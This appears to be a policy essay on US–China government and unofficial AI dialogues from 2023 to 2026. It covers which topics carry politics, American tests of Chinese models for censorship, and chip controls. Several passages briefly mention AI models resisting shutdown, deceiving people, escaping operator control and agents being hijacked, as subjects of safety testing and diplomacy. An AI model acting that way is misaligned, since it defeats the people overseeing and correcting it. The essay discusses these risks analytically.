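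Other scholars leave ideology out of their main categories. In 2025, Qi Haotian, an associate professor at Peking University, classified AI relations between countries by how large the risks are and how easily people can identify them. In his scheme, military uses, critical infrastructure and sensitive data tend to be high-risk, while commercial uses and social services tend to be lower-risk. Technical faults are usually easy to identify, but complex interactions and slow, indirect effects are not.

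A chatbot's influence on political beliefs would be slow and indirect, which makes it an awkward subject for talks between two governments that distrust each other. They can check whether a model outputs instructions for growing a pathogen, but neither can easily show how much a year of conversations with a chatbot has changed what people think of the Party.

### American tests of Chinese models

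Washington also treats the values of foreign models as a security matter. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the Trump administration told the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Party talking points. That September the centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate and misleading Party narratives four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. The evaluation also tested security, including how easily an attacker could hijack an agent built on DeepSeek.

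The Chinese standard restricts what companies' models may say to the public, while the American tests give buyers and officials information about someone else's models. But an American who thinks a Chinese chatbot could spread the Party's views abroad should easily understand why a Chinese official worries about an American chatbot.

The tests also give Chinese opponents of talks a better argument than a remark in an essay would. The American centre that examines models for dangerous capabilities also grades them on their politics, so opponents can say that its safety work has a political purpose. They can make this complaint in diplomatic language by citing the initiative's objection to "ideological lines".

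### Which topics carry politics

Topics for talks differ in how far they would force the two governments to discuss what models may say and who decides. A rough ranking might look like this:

| Topic | Political content | Where politics could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Low | Hardly anywhere |
| Cyberattacks by criminals using AI | Low | Accusations that a government is behind them |
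| Loss of control | Low | Whom a controllable model obeys |
| Incident alerts | Low | Whether an offensive answer counts as an incident |
| Protecting children | Medium | What content is good for them |
| Model evaluations | Medium | Tests of censorship or Party narratives |
| Disinformation | High | Who decides what is false |
| Aligning AI with human values | High | Whose values |
| Free expression and surveillance | High | The subject itself |

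Unofficial talks have already made progress on topics near the top. In April 2026 Chinese and Western scientists met in London and signed a statement on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that groups with limited technical skill might gain some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR (2026), a research institute whose founding director took part. That February, Tsinghua's security centre had discussed misuse by terrorists and criminals with the Brookings Institution in Munich, and it published a report on the subject in March. Agreement is probably easier on this subject because neither government has to defend a terrorist group. But the organizers probably chose topics on which they expected to agree, and the scientists who signed the statement cannot commit their governments.

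Loss of control is almost as easy to discuss, because a test of whether a model resists being switched off works the same way whatever the model says about Taiwan. The results are less neutral, since a model that reliably obeys its operator will also obey a censor. Anyone who shares Amodei's fear that AI will entrench autocracy therefore has a reason to hesitate before discussing even loss of control with China.

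China and the United States would need to define carefully which incidents call for an alert. Under the Chinese standard, a chatbot that encourages separatism has failed a safety requirement, but American officials would not want an alert about it. The two sides could avoid this problem by limiting alerts to events such as an AI system breaking into a computer network or escaping its operator's control.

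Child protection seems less neutral when the discussion turns to content. Both governments could agree that a chatbot should not encourage a child to depend on it emotionally, and TC260 already lists emotional dependence among the risks of companion robots. But the Chinese standard also requires services for minors to promote content that is good for them, and in China, deciding what is good for children can easily become political.

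Alignment is harder because the same methods serve political and non-political ends. The Chinese standard suggests training a model on examples that human reviewers have labelled by risk, including political risk. American companies use similar training to stop their models from helping with weapons. If an American laboratory shared a more reliable way to make models refuse requests, it would therefore help Chinese censors too. If it shared its labelled examples, it would also pass on American judgments about what makes a good answer, which a Chinese security official might dislike.

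The two sides could still compare ways of checking whether a model follows its rules, without discussing who should write the rules. *Plan A* relies on a similar separation when it lets each country choose its AIs' values. The separation works well for biological weapons, because both governments want much the same rule, but badly for a project on "human values," because the title itself raises the question of who should write the rules.

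Whether both governments could accept shared evaluations depends on what the evaluations test. Washington's full set includes questions about Party narratives, and Beijing's includes questions about heroic martyrs. A joint set limited to weapons, cyberattacks and resistance to shutdown would avoid both subjects. The American centre could still test Chinese models for censorship and publish those results separately. A Chinese official could then use its work on pathogens without also having to defend its views on the Party.

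## What has limited the US–China AI talks since 2023

The American and Chinese governments have held few official AI talks and have kept them to subjects with little political content. The public record up to late November 2026 contains two sessions, in Geneva and New York, and five summits at which the presidents agreed on something about AI. Chinese officials were partly responsible for how little the talks achieved in 2024, but most of the later limits came from Washington. If fear of peaceful evolution were the main limit, we would expect Chinese officials to be the ones who put off meetings and resisted new subjects.

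| Date and place | Who met | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Woodside, California | Biden and Xi | Agreement that government experts should meet |
| May 2024, Geneva | Technology and foreign policy officials | Separate accounts, no joint statement |
| November 2024, Lima | Biden and Xi | Humans to control the use of nuclear weapons |
| May 2026, Beijing | Trump and Xi | Agreement to start a government dialogue |
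| 20 September 2026, New York | Bessent, US trade representative Jamieson Greer and Vice-Premier He Lifeng | First AI discussion within the trade talks |
| Late September 2026, Washington | Trump and Xi | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | By Bessent's account, humans to take part in major military decisions |

### Geneva and Lima

The Chinese delegation to the Geneva meeting was more mixed than critics suggest when they say that Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats. *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) lists the Foreign Ministry, a Party foreign affairs office, the ministries of science and industry, the state planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration, which writes China's AI rules. But the delegation's leader, Yang Tao, was a diplomat who headed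 the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, notes that the agencies that usually negotiate on AI governance only supported the head of the Chinese delegation. It suggests that Beijing treated the meeting much like its earlier climate talks with Washington, partly as a technical discussion and partly as a way to steady the whole relationship. The leading Americans, Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, also had backgrounds in technology policy and security rather than engineering. The Commerce Department, which runs American export controls, sent officials too.

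The two sides wanted to discuss different things. The Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC." According to Geopolitechs, they probably meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. If so, the most political item in the record of the official talks came from the American side. In the Chinese account, translated by Geopolitechs, China's officials objected to American restrictions on their country's AI industry and wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance. They still called the discussion professional and constructive.

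Some Americans complained privately that the Chinese delegation had not engaged seriously with the dangers of the most advanced models. Ryan Hass, a former White House official who now directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, puts more of the blame on poor preparation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the Biden administration's attempt "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. Poor preparation would explain the result even if ideology played no part.

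A few months later, the United States brought together a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*.

Xi and Biden agreed on one sentence in Lima in November 2024, affirming that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xi also named China's political system as a red line at that meeting. The nuclear commitment did not require either government to show the other anything. Eighteen months later, News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026) noted that they had given no further details about the commitment.

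### Two years without a session

In August 2024 the two governments had agreed to hold a second session on AI, but Biden left office before it took place.

American policy then changed more than Chinese policy did. Singer told News Times that American officials had been willing to include China partly because they were confident in their technological lead. DeepSeek's powerful model ended that confidence in early 2025. The Trump administration cited winning the race against China as a reason to loosen AI regulation. Geopolitechs describes the administration as "lukewarm" about safety talks and much more interested in chip exports.

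Meanwhile, some people close to the Chinese government were asking for talks. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* records that Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called in January 2026 for the official dialogue to resume. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks a month later. Zhao's academy appears in the credits of *Silent Contest*, so fear of American contact and support for AI talks can exist within the same state institution.

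Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 revived the subject. The American model had found thousands of serious weaknesses in operating systems and other software. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners and refused a request from Beijing, according to Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump-Xi meeting*. Chinese officials now had a reason to want warnings about such systems, and American officials had to consider what would happen when a Chinese company built one.

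On 24 April a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda for Trump's visit to Beijing. A source told the Reuters reporter Laurie Chen that China had also suggested a formal dialogue led by Bessent and China's vice finance minister, Liao Min. After the visit, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue, before the White House formally said so. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but found it "a little hard" to propose them while the two countries were competing.

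Bessent wanted only a protocol for keeping powerful models away from terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors, and thought talks could begin within four to eight weeks. The first reported session came eighteen weeks after the summit. It is not clear which side caused the delay.

### From New York to Shenzhen

That session was part of a round of trade talks in New York, a few days before Xi's state visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) devoted a single sentence to AI. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

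On the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. But in the Chinese account of their meeting, quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi said that the two countries could continue their dialogue and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI." The Chinese officials who wrote the account also said that Trump called for more cooperation, so it probably makes the conversation sound more harmonious than it was.

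The two governments then published slightly different versions of their agreement, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said that both leaders had agreed to adopt the term. China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue." The White House expected the next exchange "by November" and the State Council "in November." Both gave the dialogue the same vague subject, the risks and benefits of the technology.

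The US and China also announced a channel for AI incidents, but Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Brookings researcher Kyle Chan suggested that the two sides start cautiously by discussing incidents that are already public, and settle detailed rules on disclosure later.

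The two governments disagreed more seriously about where the dialogue might lead. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance." The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesman welcomed the dialogue and called for the UN to have a central role in governing AI. The public warning about spillover therefore came from an American official. Kratsios feared that a modest technical arrangement would grow into an international authority over AI, which is roughly what Mitrany had hoped technical agencies would do.

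Bessent had already proposed an exchange of testing standards for the Shenzhen summit. In the same speech, he said he expected the two sides to share ways to keep human judgment in command of AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the summit, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) describes the two approaches as contrasting.

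Bessent reported one agreement on his return. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says that the presidents want humans involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and, in the same sentence, that AI should not act alone in "major military actions," which would cover far less. Even the narrower version goes beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Cooperation had spread from one military danger to a related one, which is the most modest kind of spillover, and Xi evidently accepted it.

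Bessent's remarks in that report don't mention a separate session of the new dialogue, so it is unclear whether the round due in November took place or whether the two governments counted the presidents' discussion as that round. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Chips, secrets and the choice of ministry

American chip controls explain much of what happened in Geneva, since Chinese officials complained about them there and publicly said they had done so. The controls also affect how people in Beijing interpret safety proposals. A week before the May 2026 summit, the Party's main journal accused Western countries of a "systematic ecosystem blockade" against Chinese AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who takes part in unofficial talks, told Laurie Chen that China hoped Washington would distinguish governing AI from containing China's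 technology.

But chip controls explain less of what happened in 2026. Washington had eased some of them by May. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, it tightened others, including limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The presidents still reached their agreement on military AI. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the chips that Washington still lets them buy, because they wanted to build up their own supply. If he is right, Beijing has less reason than it had in 2024 to withhold safety cooperation in the hope of getting chips.

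Secrecy can explain what is missing from the agenda, but not when the two sides met. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts worry that Americans would use joint testing to gather intelligence on Chinese AI companies and sensitive government data. Beijing would probably reject inspections of a model's inner workings, but without them neither side can easily check the other's promises. Americans guard their models too, and turned down Beijing's request for Mythos. Bessent proposed that the two governments compare testing methods, which they can do without opening any models to each other.

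The choice of ministry mattered in Geneva because a diplomat responsible for relations with America naturally treated AI as part of those relations. Economic officials took over in 2026. Expectations were low partly because neither the US Treasury nor China's finance ministry specializes in AI, and their officials might treat it as one item in a larger tariff deal. Trade negotiations also leave little room to discuss human rights, which may have suited Beijing, although Bessent's standing in the Trump administration is a simpler explanation for why Beijing would want him.

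One clear advantage of the new arrangement was that Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who led the Chinese side in New York, far outranked anyone China had sent to Geneva. Chan thinks even a limited official dialogue is worth having because it gives Chinese participants a "green light from the top." A deputy minister who favours talks can point to that approval when colleagues question the talks. Engineers can join later, but without such approval they would probably say little.

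### Taiwan and the rest of the relationship

Chinese leaders often treat technical cooperation as something they can withdraw when the wider relationship goes badly. In September 2021, US climate envoy John Kerry sought China's cooperation on climate despite other disputes. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told him that Americans wanted climate work to be an oasis, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too.

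Beijing suspended climate talks and several military channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It allowed the climate talks to resume that November. In July 2024 it halted talks on nuclear arms control and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

In both cases, Beijing withdrew something Washington wanted to punish it over Taiwan. It did not claim that climate or arms-control officials were subverting the Party. Beijing could do the same with AI talks, and outsiders might mistake the punishment for a fear of contact. The Singapore research institute RSIS (2024) warned soon after Geneva that nobody could completely separate AI from the rest of the relationship.

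Disagreement over Taiwan seems to have done little harm to the AI talks so far. A month after Beijing stopped the nuclear talks, it agreed to a second AI session, and in November Xi agreed to the Lima statement, which itself concerned nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Xi told Trump that Taiwan was the most important issue between their countries, but they still decided to start an AI dialogue.

A crisis over Taiwan could give Beijing its strongest motive to ignore the incident channel just when both sides most needed it. American officials already complain that their Chinese counterparts often don't answer the existing military hotline.

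Because Beijing links the AI talks to the rest of the relationship, American statements about the Party could harm the talks indirectly. A president's remark about ending Party rule might damage the whole relationship, including the AI talks, even if nobody in Beijing thought the talks themselves were subversive. Keeping politics off the agenda would not prevent this.

### Washington's reluctance

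American reluctance fits the timing of the talks better than any Chinese motive does. Beijing warned of subversion in 2024, 2025 and 2026 and objected to chip controls throughout, so neither complaint easily explains why the talks stopped and then resumed. American interest, by contrast, fell after DeepSeek's success and Trump's return to office, then rose again after Mythos.

Many Americans who want the talks also have modest expectations. At the Brookings event where Chan spoke, James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said that arms control was not yet a suitable model for AI because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. Sheehan thought the best near-term result might fall short of cooperation.

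There is reason to discount China's apparent enthusiasm somewhat, though. Once Trump had rejected global regulation, Xi could call for safety cooperation with little risk of being asked to accept burdensome limits. Before the Geneva meeting, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that China joins international AI discussions partly to gain insight and influence, and partly to look like a responsible power. A government with those motives would want meetings even if it didn't intend to restrict its own AI.

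Beijing is not asking for talks on rights or domestic governance either. A larger UN role would bring in more countries without adding those subjects. Some Chinese analysts also worry that a two-power arrangement would weaken Beijing's claim to speak for developing countries, which gives Beijing its own reason to keep the bilateral talks modest.

### What Chinese officials say about subversion

No Chinese official seems to have publicly cited political subversion as a reason to limit AI talks. Officials' recorded complaints are about American restrictions on Chinese technology, and their requests are about fairness and the UN.

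This silence is weak evidence that the fear plays no part. An official who thought the talks were subversive would be more likely to say so in a confidential notice like Document No. 9 than at a press conference. Officials also probably have a better chance of winning a concession by complaining about chips than about subversion. Those who favour the talks have no reason to mention the danger.

But Beijing discusses peaceful evolution openly elsewhere. Chen Yixin wrote about it in a leading Party journal, and *Silent Contest* criticised particular kinds of exchange by name. If AI talks had become a favourite target of such critics, we might expect at least one of them to have attacked the talks by name.

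Beijing's actions are more informative. It was seeking a formal AI dialogue within weeks of Chen's article. On 13 May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that Western researchers link to Chen's ministry, published an essay on relations with the United States, which argued that only the two countries together had the resources to lead the world towards effective AI governance.

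In September, days after China's commerce ministry attacked Amodei's slowdown plan, Chinese negotiators discussed AI in New York. A spokesman for the ministry announced the session as the first of its kind, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the Washington summit, the US and China also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *Silent Contest* had described such communications as an American tactic for changing China.

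Chinese experts did ask for narrow talks, but the reasons they gave were not about peaceful evolution. Xiao called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and wanted to work on risks both countries clearly share. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed a short list that included cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear command. AI Safety China quotes Cai's warning that "AI security" should not become an excuse to restrict open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers. Cai wanted a narrow agenda to protect the kind of contact that an official who feared peaceful evolution would want it to limit.

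The two governments have not yet tried broad talks. Apart from the American complaint in Geneva about the misuse of AI, neither appears to have put rights or domestic politics on the agenda. Chinese fear of subversion may still have limited the talks if American officials never proposed these subjects because they expected Beijing to refuse them.

### The unofficial dialogues

Experts from the two countries kept meeting while their governments did not. The longest-running series on AI and security, between Brookings and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua, began in October 2019 and had reached its fourteenth round by February 2026. The two teams meet quietly in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation (*Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, 2024).

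These meetings are more technical than the official ones. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a round in Dubai with more than 30 people, including Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official. Participants discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and worked through hypothetical cases involving non-state actors and AI systems that behave inconsistently. They also considered what might follow from the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

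Three months later, more than 40 people met in Munich. They tried to agree on what "loss of control" means and discussed alignment as a way to prevent it. Treating alignment as a control problem let them avoid the question of whose values an AI should have.

David Edelman, an American participant, says the series depends on "mutual interest" rather than trust. Experts can test an idea over many hours, and either government can disown the result. Hass finds that progress is uneven, with several meetings that seem to achieve nothing followed by a sudden advance.

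Geopolitechs, whose author has attended some unofficial exchanges, reports that the two sides mean different things by "AI safety." Chinese policymakers and companies care most about current problems such as chip restrictions, copyright, human-like chatbots and content rules. The Americans worry more about catastrophes and future AI agents that might deceive people or escape control. Some Chinese experts ask why a country without a basic federal AI law should lead the discussion, and Americans reply that state laws and existing regulators already cover some of what such a law would. The author thinks most participants try to keep politics out of the exchanges and are willing to admit that the other country does some things well.

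Other unofficial meetings cover subjects that American officials would rather keep out of safety talks. Former officials, scholars and people from industry discussed semiconductors off the record in Beijing in October 2025, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). In August 2026, Chinese government agencies met with the Asia Society and other Americans at a "Track 1.5" meeting, which mixes officials with outsiders. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) lists political trust, trade and AI among the meeting's subjects.

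The Tsinghua–Brookings series, in which private foundations pay for Chinese experts to spend days abroad with Americans, continued through the two-year gap in official talks. Beijing would have had good reason to stop it if it feared contact itself. Security officials may still have influenced the choice of participants, since organizers do not usually say whom they left out or who could not get permission to travel. Recruiting Western participants is also difficult. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Laurie Chen that it had become harder to get senior Western figures to engage directly with China on AI.

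These meetings probably survive partly because they are small and private. A security official can easily keep track of a few dozen chosen experts, many of whom have met before. Several hundred young engineers working in each other's laboratories would be much harder to supervise, and the official talks have produced no such exchange.
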